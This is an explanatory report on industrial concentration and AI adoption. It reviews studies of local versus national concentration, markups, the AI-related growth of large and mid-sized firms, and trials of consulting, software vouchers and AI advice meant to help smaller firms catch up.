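These studies measure concentration across the whole country, but a shopper in Denver can't easily use a supermarket in Boston. Suppose 100 towns of equal size each have one shop, and a different firm owns each shop. The national HHI is 100, because every firm has 1% of sales, but the HHI in each town is 10,000. If a chain then opens everywhere and takes half the sales in each town, the national HHI rises to about 2,500 and the local one falls to 5,000.

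Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021), in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, used a commercial database of sales and employment at individual US workplaces to measure concentration between 1990 and 2014. National concentration rose, while concentration in counties, metropolitan areas and ZIP codes fell on average, with the fastest declines in the smallest areas. Industries with falling local concentration accounted for 78% of employment and 72% of sales.

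Much of the decline in local concentration came from large firms opening new branches. When a Walmart store opened, the HHI in its postal area fell by about 1,500 points on the 10,000-point scale, and the number of shops there stayed higher for at least seven years. National and local trends diverged especially strongly in services, retail and a group that includes finance, so the same pattern probably holds for regional banks.

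Falling local concentration is good for shoppers, but not necessarily for mid-sized firms. In the example of 100 towns, every local shop loses half its sales. A regional bank could likewise lose customers to a national one even as people in its area have more banks to choose from. The study weakens the claim that large firms face less competition, but it is consistent with large firms pulling ahead.

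### Efficiency or market power

Rising concentration can mean that the best firms are winning customers, or that large firms face too little competition. Syverson (2019), in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, argues that concentration can't show which is happening, because it results from costs and buyers' tastes as well as competition.

In the first of two standard models, named after the economist Antoine Cournot, firms sell identical products and each decides how much to produce. In this model, margins rise with concentration. The average profit margin, as a share of the price, equals the HHI (with market shares as fractions) divided by ε, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. In the earlier market with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, the HHI is 0.26, so the average margin is 13% if ε is 2. If the two leaders each gain five points and the other two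 each lose five, the HHI rises to 0.29 and the margin to 14.5%.

In the second kind of model, firms have different costs and sell different products, as in the sales formula above. If buyers become more willing to switch between products, low-cost firms gain share and markups fall, so concentration rises as competition gets tougher. Tougher competition can even raise profits. In Syverson's worked example, making products half as distinct lowers the average gap between price and cost by about 21% but raises the average surviving firm's profit by about 26%, because the survivors sell much more.

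Markups are a more direct measure of market power, but economists must estimate them because firms don't report what one more unit costs to make. Autor and colleagues estimated markups in US manufacturing using four methods. In one, the average markup, weighted by firm size, rose from about 1.2 in 1982 to 1.8 in 2012. The median firm's markup was flat or falling in some estimates, so large firms account for most of the rise. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues cite other research that finds flat markups, in particular industries and overall.

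Much of the uncertainty comes from fixed costs, which matter especially for AI. In an earlier example, AI cut the cost of one more unit by $10 and so raised the firm's markup from 1.2 to 1.33. If the fixed cost of the AI works out to $10 per unit sold, the firm earns no more than before. An economist who sees the higher markup but not the AI bill would conclude that the firm had become more profitable. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that census data leave out some fixed inputs, such as software, and that the omission may be worse for large firms.

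They still think weak antitrust enforcement is unlikely to be the main reason for rising concentration. Similar trends appeared in Europe, where antitrust authorities have acted more aggressively against large firms, and the US industries that became more concentrated were also more innovative. Kwon and colleagues found no long-run trend in corporate profitability over the century in which concentration rose, although their study does not measure market power. Syverson considers greater market power a leading explanation for several economic trends, but he regards the evidence as unsettled, with estimates of its effects ranging from trivial to massive.

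A mid-sized firm can respond by lowering its own costs if leaders win because they are more efficient. But if leaders win because of barriers to entry, such as licences or exclusive contracts, the firm could match their costs and still not get their customers.

### From earlier software to AI

Bessen's results are the closest precedent for AI, but they concern software that leading firms develop for themselves. Rivals can rent AI and gain some of the know-how that supposedly stopped spreading from the leaders, so AI could strengthen or weaken the earlier trend toward market concentration.

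These studies can't show which of these is happening now, because their data end between 2012 and 2018. They also don't measure how far AI lowers a leader's costs relative to a mid-sized rival's, or how readily that rival's customers would switch, and both are inputs to the sales formula. An estimate for one industry wouldn't transfer easily to another, because the same cost gap would produce very different market shares for a fuel distributor and a maker of specialised machinery.

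The long rise in concentration is also a baseline for judging AI's effect. If the top four firms' share in the average retail industry rose by two points between 2022 and 2027, that would be no faster than its average pace in the three decades before 2012, so it would not be evidence that AI had sped up the rise.

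## What happened to concentration as AI spread

The research on superstar firms and earlier software mostly covers the years before ordinary companies adopted AI. Other economists have since measured AI use directly and found that, between 2010 and 2018, the listed US companies that invested most in AI grew faster, and industries that invested more became more concentrated. From 2019 to 2025, the link between AI and concentration almost disappeared, even though many more firms were using AI.

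### Counting AI specialists

Few companies publish what they spend on AI, so Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, counted the people who worked on it. They used résumés covering about 64% of US workers, and 180 million job advertisements. To identify AI skills, they measured what share of the advertisements asking for each skill also mentioned a core AI term such as "machine learning". The share was 90% for TensorFlow, a software library for building models, and 0.3% for Microsoft Office. They then searched the résumés for the skills with the highest shares.

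AI specialists made up 0.04% of listed companies' staff in 2007 and 0.29% in 2018. The main analysis covers 1,052 listed companies outside the technology sector, to focus on firms that use AI rather than invent it. A rise of one standard deviation in a company's share of AI specialists between 2010 and 2018 was associated with about 20% more sales, 18% more employees and a 22% higher market value. These companies' sales began to grow faster than others' two to three years after the hiring, and had not been growing faster beforehand.

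A company might still hire AI specialists because it expects to grow, so Babina and colleagues used old recruiting ties to isolate hiring that was unrelated to a company's prospects. Companies tend to hire from the same few universities year after year, and some universities did strong AI research long before businesses cared about it. When commercial demand took off around 2012, companies that already recruited at those universities could find specialists more easily. Counting only the AI hiring that these ties predict, the researchers estimated that one standard deviation more AI hiring raised sales by 32%. That is larger than the estimate from a simple comparison, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference.

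Universities that are strong in AI are usually strong in other fields too, so a company's ties to them could help it in ways unrelated to AI. The researchers adjusted for ties to top-ten universities and to those strong in computer science generally, and found that the AI ties did not predict growth before 2010. Even so, the method may be more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) used the same ties to study patents, and its estimate implies that adopting AI multiplies a firm's patents more than 400 times, which can't be right.

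### New products instead of lower costs

The growth that Babina and colleagues found came with more new products, not lower costs, although the argument for large incumbents usually starts from a cost advantage. Companies that hired more AI specialists saw their production costs rise almost as fast as their sales, and their sales per worker did not change noticeably. They registered about 13% more trademarks and 24% more product patents, but no more patents on production processes. Examples of the new products include an AI-driven trading platform at JPMorgan Chase and Caterpillar machinery that uses AI to improve safety.

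In the sales formula used earlier, a better product raises sales much as a lower price does, so a firm can still gain market share by using this kind of AI. But rivals can copy new products more easily than improvements in a firm's internal work.

Acharya and colleagues did find an effect on productivity. They identified 518 adopters among 2,600 listed US companies from records of installed AI software, which include tools bought from suppliers such as Microsoft. After adoption, productivity rose by about 9% at the adopters and fell by 0.7% at the other firms. Their data run to 2021, three years later than the résumé data, so the gains may have taken longer to appear. They also report that large firms were not the main source of the increase in patents.

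### Which companies grew

Babina and colleagues divided the companies in each sector into thirds by number of employees in 2010. The table shows the change in each group associated with one standard deviation more AI hiring.

| Change, 2010–2018 | Smallest third | Middle third | Largest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0% | +18% | +20% |
| Employees | −2% | +16% | +18% |
| Market value | +1% | +17% | +24% |

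The effects of AI in the smallest third of listed companies are indistinguishable from zero. Babina and colleagues find that the benefit rises with size, but most of the rise comes between the smallest third and the middle third. For sales, the middle third gained nearly as much as the largest. Removing the biggest 5% of companies made little difference to the overall results. AI therefore left the smallest listed companies behind in this period, but not the mid-sized ones.

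Rice and Guerrini's results, described earlier, point the other way, since mid-sized adopters lost the most revenue growth in their data. Babina's team counted the AI specialists that US companies had hired. Rice and Guerrini identified adopters around the world from what executives told investors, so their adopters could include companies that discussed AI long before they had anyone to build it.

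In the résumé data, a company with eight times the sales of another in 2010 increased its share of AI specialists by about 0.23 standard deviations more over the next eight years. If each standard deviation is worth 20% of sales, a rough estimate is that AI raised the larger company's sales by about 4.5% relative to the smaller one's over the whole period, or roughly 0.5% a year.

The extra sales would in turn lead to more AI hiring, but only enough to add another 0.1% to sales. Babina and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop between AI investment and firm size, but by their estimates it is very weak. However, the gap between the smallest companies and the rest grew faster, because the smallest gained nothing from their AI hiring.

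### Concentration before 2019

Across 275 US industries, one standard deviation more AI hiring was associated with a rise between 2010 and 2018 of 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points in the top company's share of listed companies' sales, and of 120 to 180 points in the HHI. The lower figures allow for differences between industries in size and pay, and are only weakly significant. Official data for 2012 to 2017, which include private companies, show a larger rise in the HHI. Babina and colleagues caution that the link may not be causal, because industries that invest heavily in AI may differ in other ways.

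Total industry sales also grew by about 17% more for each standard deviation increase in AI hiring. If a leader's share rises from 30% to 31.4% while its industry grows by 17%, the other companies' sales still grow by about 15%. They lose a little market share but sell much more than they would if the industry had not grown.

### Evidence from China

Lu, Phillips and Yang, who found that AI raised concentration in China, avoid one weakness of the American studies because their data cover every registered Chinese firm, listed or not, from 2007 to 2018. They compared industries before and after 2013, when the government let foreign suppliers such as Microsoft and Amazon into the market and the price of rented computing fell sharply. If AI favours large firms, cheaper computing should have helped them most in the industries that used AI most.

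After 2013, firms in industries more exposed to AI became less likely to close. One standard deviation more exposure lowered the chance of closure by 6–7%. This held for medium-sized and large firms, but small firms became more likely to close. Firms in these industries were also less likely to become takeover targets, and only large ones found it easier to raise money from investors.

As in the US résumé data, medium-sized firms gained, at least in terms of survival. But the measure of AI is crude. Lu, Phillips and Yang counted the firms whose official business description in 2012 contained words such as "algorithms", "intelligence" or "automation", so the results may partly reflect automated production lines. Most of the industries that scored high on AI but low on cloud computing were in manufacturing. The Chinese government also introduced policies to promote AI and cloud computing in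 2013, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of cheaper computing.

### AI pricing

A firm can also use AI to set prices, which may raise its profit without lowering its costs or taking customers from rivals. Suppose a product costs $80 to make, and one customer would pay up to $100 and another up to $115. A firm that can't tell them apart earns the most, $40, by charging both $100. A firm whose AI predicts what each will pay charges $100 and $115 and earns $55. Its average markup rises from 1.25 to 1.34, but its share of customers stays the same.

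*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tracks adoption through job advertisements that mention both pricing and AI skills. Their share of US advertisements for pricing jobs rose from 0.12% in 2010 to 1.34% in early 2024. Larger and more productive companies were more likely to post them. Between 2010 and 2023, sales, employment and markups grew faster at listed companies that adopted AI pricing than at those that did not, and the gap was wider among larger companies.

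The markup effect is small. According to the Kansas City Fed, a company whose AI share of pricing jobs was one percentage point higher had about 0.3% more cumulative markup growth. That would raise a markup of 1.2 to about 1.204. Adams and colleagues note that their measure misses companies that buy pricing tools from a supplier, which small firms are especially likely to do. The data therefore probably overstate how concentrated AI pricing is among large firms.

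### After 2019

Firooz and colleagues repeated the concentration test using job advertisements and extended it to 2025. The share of US advertisements asking for AI skills rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to 2.56% in 2025, growing fastest after ChatGPT appeared. The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the growth of an industry's share of AI jobs.

| Change in the industry | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
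|---|---|---|
| Top company's share, industries with at least five listed companies | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
| Top company's share, all industries | +5.6 points | −1.8 points |
| HHI, industries with at least five listed companies | +30% | +1% |
| HHI, all industries | +23% | −2% |
| Markup, industries with at least five listed companies | +5.3% | +4.2% |
| Markup, all industries | −0.2% | +3.6% |

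None of the concentration estimates for 2019–2025 is distinguishable from zero. The difference from the earlier period is too large to be due to chance alone, but the new estimate is imprecise. For industries with at least five listed companies, it is consistent with anything from a fall of about 2.5 points in the top company's share to a rise of about 2.7, so a link as weak as the 1.4 points from the résumé data is still possible.

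Both teams find that AI and concentration rose together before 2019, but their estimates for that period also differ widely, at 8.1 or 5.6 points from job advertisements and 1.4 to 2.2 points from résumés. The teams used different measures of AI and weighted industries differently.

Firooz and colleagues suggest that something, most likely adoption by smaller firms, began to offset the advantage of size. Another possibility is that job advertisements became a worse guide to who uses AI. A company that trains its own models has to advertise for specialists, but one that subscribes to a chatbot may not. If many newer adopters only subscribe, the measure misses them, and a real link would look weaker than it is. The markup result counts somewhat against this explanation, because a measure that no longer tracked AI use should not predict markups either.

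Something other than AI could also explain the earlier link. Online shopping, for instance, may have both moved sales towards a few retailers and led those retailers to hire AI specialists.

Because the sample includes only listed companies, the top company's share is its share of listed companies' sales, not of the whole industry's. If five listed companies each have a fifth of those sales and private investors buy one and delist it, the share of each remaining company rises to 25%, even if no customer switches companies.

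### Why markups kept rising

The evidence linking AI to higher markups is firmer for 2019–2025 than for 2010–2018. Firooz and colleagues found the link in the later period whether or not they included industries with fewer than five listed companies. In the earlier period it disappears when they include those industries, so their results only partly support their conclusion that the link stayed positive throughout. Babina and colleagues also found no change in markups at companies that invested in AI in 2010–2018. A 4.2% rise would take a markup from 1.2 to 1.25.

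Rising markups and flat concentration would be consistent with leaders keeping their savings as profit. But the markup is an industry average, so it cannot show whether the leader or its mid-sized rivals gained most. It is also a simple ratio of sales to the cost of goods sold, which leaves out much of the fixed spending on AI.

### A model in which concentration rises and then falls

Firooz and colleagues explain the change after 2019 with the model mentioned earlier, in which concentration first rises and then falls as AI spreads. The model works in four steps.

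More productive firms are larger, and buyers are less sensitive to larger firms' prices. A 1% price rise reduces a firm's sales volume by about 7.21 × q^(−0.24) %, where q is the firm's output relative to a typical firm's. This gives a typical firm a markup of 1.16 and a firm with three times the output a markup of 1.22.

Each firm then compares its profit with and without AI, and adopts if

π(AI) − Ωφ > π(no AI),

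where φ is the firm's productivity and Ω sets the fixed cost of adoption. A firm that is 10% more productive than the typical firm pays 10% more to adopt, but it sells roughly half as much again, so adoption is more worthwhile for it. Every firm above a certain productivity therefore adopts, and every firm below it does not.

When AI gets cheaper or better, the largest firms, which already use it, use more of it. Their costs fall and they gain market share. If few other firms are close to the threshold for adopting it, this is the main effect, and concentration rises.

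Cheaper AI also leads smaller firms to adopt it and win back some of the sales they had lost. Once enough of them do, concentration falls.

An invented industry of eleven firms illustrates the pattern. One firm starts with 30% of sales, two mid-sized firms start with 15% each and eight small firms start with 5% each. These shares come from the earlier sales formula with an elasticity of 5.

| Stage | Leader | Each mid-sized firm | Each small firm | HHI |
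|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 30.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 1,550 |
| Leader adopts and cuts its costs by 5% | 34.5% | 14.0% | 4.7% | 1,758 |
| AI improves and cuts the leader's costs by 10% | 39.5% | 13.0% | 4.3% | 2,046 |
| Mid-sized firms adopt and also cut costs by 10% | 34.8% | 17.4% | 3.8% | 1,931 |
| Small firms adopt too | 30.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 1,550 |

Adoption can also spread because the fixed cost falls, for example when connecting AI to old software becomes easier. Existing users have already paid that cost, so they have little reason to change what they do. Concentration still rises at first, because the earliest new adopters are also large, and falls once smaller firms follow.

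The average markup keeps rising when AI itself gets cheaper, but it eventually drops when the fixed cost falls, because smaller firms with lower markups gain share. Firooz and colleagues infer from the positive link in the data that better and cheaper AI has driven adoption so far. They estimate that the relative price of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, fell by about 98% between 2010 and 2025.

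### The role of data in the model

Concentration rises and then falls in the main version of the model, where a firm's own data does not improve its AI, and also in the version mentioned earlier, where it does.

This result weakens the idea that data must let large incumbents pull ahead indefinitely, but this version of the model tests only a mild advantage. By a rough calculation, its settings give a firm with ten times as much data about 3% more output from the same staff and AI. Jones and Tonetti's formula, which is based on a guess, gives 15%. The advantage in the model would grow if AI took over a larger part of firms' work. Whether concentration would still fall if data mattered five times as much is an open question.

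### Where the US is on the curve

The forecast that further adoption will reduce US concentration assumes that the country, with about 18% of firms using AI, is already past the point at which concentration peaks in the model, about 15%. The gap between those two figures comes from a small error in the model's fit. Firooz and colleagues set the model to match an adoption rate of 18%, but the closest it came was 15.2%, so its version of today's economy is at the peak. Concentration hardly changes near the peak, so the model predicts little change in concentration over the next few points of adoption.

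The timing also fits the model poorly. Adoption was probably well below 15% for most of 2019 to 2025. The model implies that concentration should still have risen with AI during that period, though more slowly, but the data show almost no link.

A bigger problem is that the model's firms are too equal in size, with no giants like JPMorgan. The top 15.2% of firms in the model employ 33.8% of workers, whereas the largest 1% of US corporations made 80% of all corporate sales in 2018, according to Kwon and colleagues. The model reproduces the share of workers at firms that use AI, but for the wrong reason. In reality the share is low because many large firms haven't adopted AI. Even in the Census Bureau's top size class, only about 35% use it. In the model, every firm above the threshold adopts, so no large firm adopts late.

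The paper, published in August 2026, is also marked as an incomplete draft. Its finding that a small subsidy for AI users would benefit society depends on the same settings.

### What the model implies for mid-sized firms

A fall in concentration in the model would not necessarily mean that mid-sized firms were catching up with industry leaders. The model measures concentration as the share of sales going to the top 10% of firms, a group that includes both JPMorgan and Zions. That group could lose sales to small firms while JPMorgan pulled further ahead of Zions. Firooz and colleagues find the same rise and fall for the top 1%, but that group would also include both banks.

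The model's logic is more encouraging than its measure of concentration. Mid-sized firms cross the adoption threshold before small ones, so for a time they have AI and their smaller rivals do not. In the invented industry, each mid-sized firm's share falls from 15% to 13% while only the leader uses AI, then rises to 17.4% once the mid-sized firms adopt it and win sales from the leader and from small firms. When the small firms adopt too, every firm's share returns to its starting level.

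The model does not show how long any of these periods would last, because it compares settled states and leaves out the transition between them. It also has a fixed number of firms, none of which closes. A real mid-sized firm that loses an eighth of its market share while the leader is ahead may not have the money to adopt AI later. In China, AI did seem to affect which firms survived, but medium-sized firms were among those it protected.

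The model also assumes that every adopter can get the same AI at the same price, so a late adopter can match the leader's tools at once. Mid-sized firms would gain less if they adopted a weaker version. In the invented industry, if the leader's costs fall by 10% and mid-sized firms' costs fall by only 5%, each mid-sized firm ends up with 15.0% of sales, the same as before anyone used AI. The leader's share rises to 37.3%, and all of that gain comes from the small firms.

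## Whether transformation programmes help mid-sized firms catch up

A mid-sized firm that adopts AI late has to catch up through a transformation programme. The sixth premise of the argument that large incumbents pull further ahead is that such a programme does not close the gap.

A programme can raise a firm's adoption of new tools, raise its productivity or help it gain on larger rivals. Adoption is the easiest to measure because evaluators can ask firms about it. Productivity is harder because a firm's results change for many reasons, so evaluators need to compare it with similar firms outside the programme. To see whether a firm gained on larger rivals, they also need the rivals' results. Large incumbents could pull further ahead even if every programme raised adoption and productivity.

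### Management consulting in India

Management consulting is the best-tested precedent for transformation programmes. It tries to build organisational capital, which also seems to help firms adopt AI. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 17 large Indian textile firms. The researchers gave randomly chosen plants free consulting on routines such as recording quality defects, tracking stock and holding daily factory meetings. They gave control plants only a diagnosis of their problems.

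Productivity rose by 17% in the first year at the plants that got the full consulting, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. According to Innovation Growth Lab's record of the trial, quality defects fell by about a third and annual profit rose by about $325,000. The consultants charged the researchers a reduced price of $75,000 per treated plant and put the market price at up to $250,000. Even at the market price, the extra profit would have covered the cost within a year.

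It is odd that firms had not already made such a profitable change. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, attributes this mainly to a lack of information, though it calls the evidence speculative. Owners had often heard of simple practices, such as measuring defects, but did not believe these would be profitable. They often did not know that less common practices existed.

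The control firms received roughly what a transformation framework provides, an expert's account of their weaknesses, and they typically did not adopt the more complex practices. The trial did not compare this diagnosis with no help, so the diagnosis may have had some effect, but the measured gains came from help with carrying out the recommendations.

In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had too little time. They were still well ahead of the control plants in both practices and performance.

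Few of the practices had spread from one firm to another, but many had spread from the plants that received consulting to other plants in the same firm. A firm with many sites can reuse each improvement more often, as with earlier software, so consulting also helps larger firms more per dollar spent.

### Group consulting in Colombia

The price of the Indian programme would put off most smaller firms and governments. Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie (2020), in *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*, tested two cheaper versions with the Colombian government, which hired a non-profit productivity centre to deliver them. The 159 firms in the trial made car parts and had 58 employees on average. All of them got a diagnosis, and the researchers then divided them at random into three groups of 53:

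- One group got 500 hours of individual consulting, at about $29,000 per firm.
- Another got 408 hours of consulting in groups of three to eight firms from the same region, at about $10,500 per firm.
- The control group got nothing beyond the diagnosis.

The researchers scored each firm on 141 management practices. Both kinds of consulting raised scores by 8–10 percentage points above the control group's average of 56%. Over the next three to four years, however, the clearest performance gains were at firms that had received group consulting. Their sales rose by 28–33% relative to the control group, and they added 6 to 15 workers each. Their labour productivity also seemed to rise, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimated sales gain from individual consulting was 5–13%, which was not statistically significant.

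Surprisingly, the cheaper programme did better. Iacovone and colleagues suggest that specialists from each firm learned from their counterparts at the others. Firms improved more when their whole group learned more, and having one very well-run member made little difference. With only 53 firms in each arm, though, chance may explain part of the difference. In group consulting, as in a data pool, small firms learn things together that none of them could learn alone.

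The same researchers returned to these firms for *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney, 2026). They followed the firms through official records because small firms become less willing to answer surveys over time, as one of the researchers explains on a World Bank blog. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Group Consulting Produces Lasting Economic Gains for Auto Parts Firms in Colombia* reports that, after eight to ten years, firms that had received group consulting were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to have survived than the control firms. Among the survivors, employment was 28% higher, sales 55% higher and profits 48% higher. The estimated effects of individual consulting were about half as large and too imprecise to be sure of.

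A 55% lead in sales after nine years amounts to about 5% of extra growth a year. This may understate the consulting's effect, because it improved survival most among the worst-managed firms. Some of the surviving treated firms would probably have closed without the consulting, and they lower the treated group's average sales.

The Colombian trial is strong evidence that a programme can help smaller firms, and that the benefit can grow with time. It is weaker evidence about AI and about companies like Zions, which has about 10,000 employees, while the largest firm in the trial had 310. The firms had also applied to take part, so the results may not hold for firms that see no need for help.

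Many firms would see no need for a transformation programme, because managers tend to overrate their own firms. On a five-point scale used in international surveys of management, Colombian manufacturers scored 2.50 on average, but their managers rated them 3.76. American managers came much closer, rating their firms 3.57 against an actual score of 3.32. This is a problem for any transformation framework in which companies score themselves, since the firms that most need a programme may be the least likely to realise they need it.

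### Software vouchers in Britain and Spain

Most public schemes for smaller firms are much less intensive than consulting. Britain's Help to Grow: Digital offered a discount of up to half the price of approved software, capped at £5,000. The government set aside £296 million and aimed to reach 100,000 firms by March 2025. RSM UK's government-commissioned *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023) reports that the scheme opened in January 2022 and closed to applicants in February 2023. By then it had issued 1,377 vouchers, and firms had redeemed 830 of them.

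Even if every redeemed voucher had been worth the full £5,000, the discounts would have totalled about £4.2 million, or 1.4% of the budget. Many firms had never heard of the scheme, and others found that the approved software, which covered only accounting, customer records and online sales, did not suit them. The government had planned to add one-to-one expert advice but closed the scheme before doing so.

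RSM UK planned to compare users with similar firms that did not take part, but dropped this when the scheme closed early. It relied instead on interviews and surveys, including a follow-up survey that only 106 firms answered. Three-quarters of them said they would not have bought the software without the voucher, and 35% said it had raised their sales, directly or indirectly. Firms that never redeemed their vouchers also reported higher sales, so the survey does not show that the scheme caused the increase. RSM UK also found that many users were already digitally aware and knew what software they wanted, although the scheme was meant to reach firms that did not know.

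Spain's Kit Digital is far larger and has had much better take-up. It had a budget of €3,067 million and a target of 676,000 small firms and self-employed people, or about €4,500 each. By November 2025 it had made more than 860,000 grants, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025), and recipients had finished more than 500,000 projects.

The first round of Kit Digital grants went to firms with 10 to 49 employees. *Evaluación de resultados de la primera convocatoria de empresas beneficiarias* (2025), by Red.es, the public body that runs the programme, is based on a survey of 4,918 recipients in 2024. The share of firms with a high or very high level of digital technology rose from 38% before the programme to 51% after it. Firms most often bought websites and software for managing business processes. Some said the catalogue lacked AI, among other things.

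Red.es surveyed no firms outside the programme, so the 13-point rise includes any increase that would have happened anyway. That may be a large part of it, since 67% of recipients said they would probably have bought similar tools in the future without the grant. If 67% of the rise would also have happened without the grants, Kit Digital added only about four points. This is a rough guess, because the grants led some of those firms to buy the tools years earlier than they otherwise would have.

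The evidence on productivity is weaker still. The ministry says that Kit Digital raised productivity by "up to 65%" and attributes the figure to the Red.es study. "Up to" gives the best case, not the average, and the figure does not appear in the study's executive summary. The summary reports that recipients' average revenue rose by 18% between 2021 and 2023. Many firms without a grant must have grown too, because those were years of high inflation and recovery from the pandemic.

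Coyle and colleagues ask whether smaller firms adopt less AI because they lack money or because they lack organisational capability. The answer should determine what kind of help a government offers, such as vouchers to supply money or consulting to build capability. The Spanish survey suggests that firms lack both. Only 35% of recipients said they had the money to adapt to changes in their market, and 66% found it difficult to work out which technology would suit them.

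Governments nevertheless spend mostly on tools. Spain pays for advice through a separate scheme, Kit Consulting. *Digital Spain 2026*, by the technology trade association DigitalES, reports that the government has granted nearly 880,000 Kit Digital vouchers but only a little over 23,000 for Kit Consulting. Advice, the kind of help with the best evidence behind it, therefore reached about one firm for every 38 that got a voucher for tools.

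The British government has since turned to AI, publishing adoption plans for individual sectors in June and July 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Its yearly survey of businesses will show whether AI use rises, but not whether the plans caused any rise.

### AI advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Few trials have tested help with AI specifically, and the firms in them are small. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. They gave a randomly chosen group a GPT-4 assistant that they could ask for business advice at any time.

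The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on the average firm's revenue or profit. The average seems to combine two opposite effects. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better.

Suppose two shops make monthly profits of $100 and $150, and both shopkeepers get the same tool. If the tool cuts the weaker shop's profit by 10% and raises the stronger shop's by 15%, they make $90 and $172.50, and the stronger shop's lead grows from 50% to 92%. The gain for strong performers is less certain than the loss for weak ones, but the difference between the groups is clearer than either effect.

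The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they put different parts of it into practice. Choosing well takes good judgement, and a chatbot leaves that choice to the user. In the Colombian trial, consultants helped firms choose and carry out changes, and survival improved most among the firms with the weakest management. The two trials were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that weaker firms need help with decisions more than access to a tool.

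### Teaching start-ups where to use AI

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, tested a programme closer to what transformation frameworks promise. They argue that firms often fail to gain from AI because they do not know where in their work it would create value. The experiment included 515 fast-growing start-ups in a training programme run by the business school INSEAD.

*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes an experiment in which all the start-ups got advanced AI models, credits to spend on them and technical training. A randomly chosen half also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the other half attended workshops on general business skills. Any difference between the two halves therefore came from learning where to use AI, not from having it.

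Over ten weeks, the start-ups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, particularly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment and did not need more staff.

The revenue figure is easy to misread because only about a third of the start-ups had any revenue when they joined, according to the blogger Buteau's summary in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. One went from nothing to $40,000 during the programme. A new company can double its sales by signing one or two customers, but a distributor with 2,000 employees cannot. A start-up can also reorganise its work in a few days because it has few established processes to change. Founders also reported some of the data themselves.

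Revenue gains from the programme were largest among the most successful start-ups, those at the 90th percentile and above. This does not show that the start-ups that were strongest at the outset gained most, because the ranking is by revenue at the end. But results became more unequal, even though all the firms had the same tools and those in the treated half had the same lessons.

### Surveys of successful companies

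Companies that sell AI services often publish studies with more encouraging conclusions. Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different* reports on a study by the AI vendor Larridin, which scored companies on how specifically they described their use of AI in regulatory filings. Revenue at the highest-scoring companies grew about 8 percentage points faster. Larridin's chief technology officer concluded that companies should measure their AI adoption and their staff's proficiency.

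The growth may be real, but the most likely explanation is selective reporting, since companies have results to describe when their AI projects succeed and a reason to stay vague when they fail. Surveys by consultancies have the same problem, including those in which BCG and McKinsey sort companies by their progress with AI.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 mid-sized companies run programmes that have no effect. Half outgrow their industry over the next two years for unrelated reasons. If 40 of those 50 call their programme a success, and 10 of the other 50 do, a consultancy surveying all 100 in good faith will find that 80% of the companies reporting success outgrew their industry, compared with 20% of the rest.

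A random draw avoids this problem, because firms that do badly stay in the treated group. Evaluators also need to wait long enough before judging a programme. McElheran and colleagues found that factories lose productivity soon after they adopt AI and may gain later, so a good programme could look like a failure after one year.

### Why a programme can work and leave the rankings unchanged

The evaluations measured different things, and none of them compared the firms they helped with larger rivals.

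| Programme | Comparison group | Adoption | Productivity or sales | Gain on larger rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting, India | Plants with a diagnosis only | Measured | Measured | Not measured |
| Consulting, Colombia | Firms with a diagnosis only | Measured | Measured | Not measured |
| Help to Grow: Digital, Britain | None | Take-up only | Users' opinions | Not measured |
| Kit Digital, Spain | None | Before and after | Users' opinions; revenue before and after | Not measured |
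| AI assistant, Kenya | Entrepreneurs without the assistant | Advice followed | Measured | Not measured |
| AI case studies, start-ups | Start-ups with AI tools only | Measured | Measured | Not measured |

A trial normally compares treated firms with similar untreated firms, so it shows whether a programme puts a firm ahead of its peers. A firm that pulls ahead of its peers may still not gain on the industry leader, which could be running a programme of its own.

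The sales formula used earlier can show how much this matters. In a hypothetical industry, one leader has 40% of sales, six mid-sized firms have 10% each, and the elasticity of substitution is 5. A good programme cuts a mid-sized firm's unit costs by 5%, while the leader's programme cuts its unit costs by 8% because the leader can reuse each improvement at more sites.

| Who runs a programme | Leader | Mid-sized firm with a programme | Mid-sized firm without one |
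|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40.0% | – | 10.0% |
| One mid-sized firm | 39.1% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| All six mid-sized firms | 35.2% | 10.8% | – |
| All six and the leader | 43.1% | 9.5% | – |
| Five of the six and the leader | 43.9% | 9.7% | 7.9% |

When only one mid-sized firm runs a programme, its share rises by two points. More than half of that gain comes from the other mid-sized firms and the rest from the leader, so mid-sized firms as a group take only about one point from the leader.

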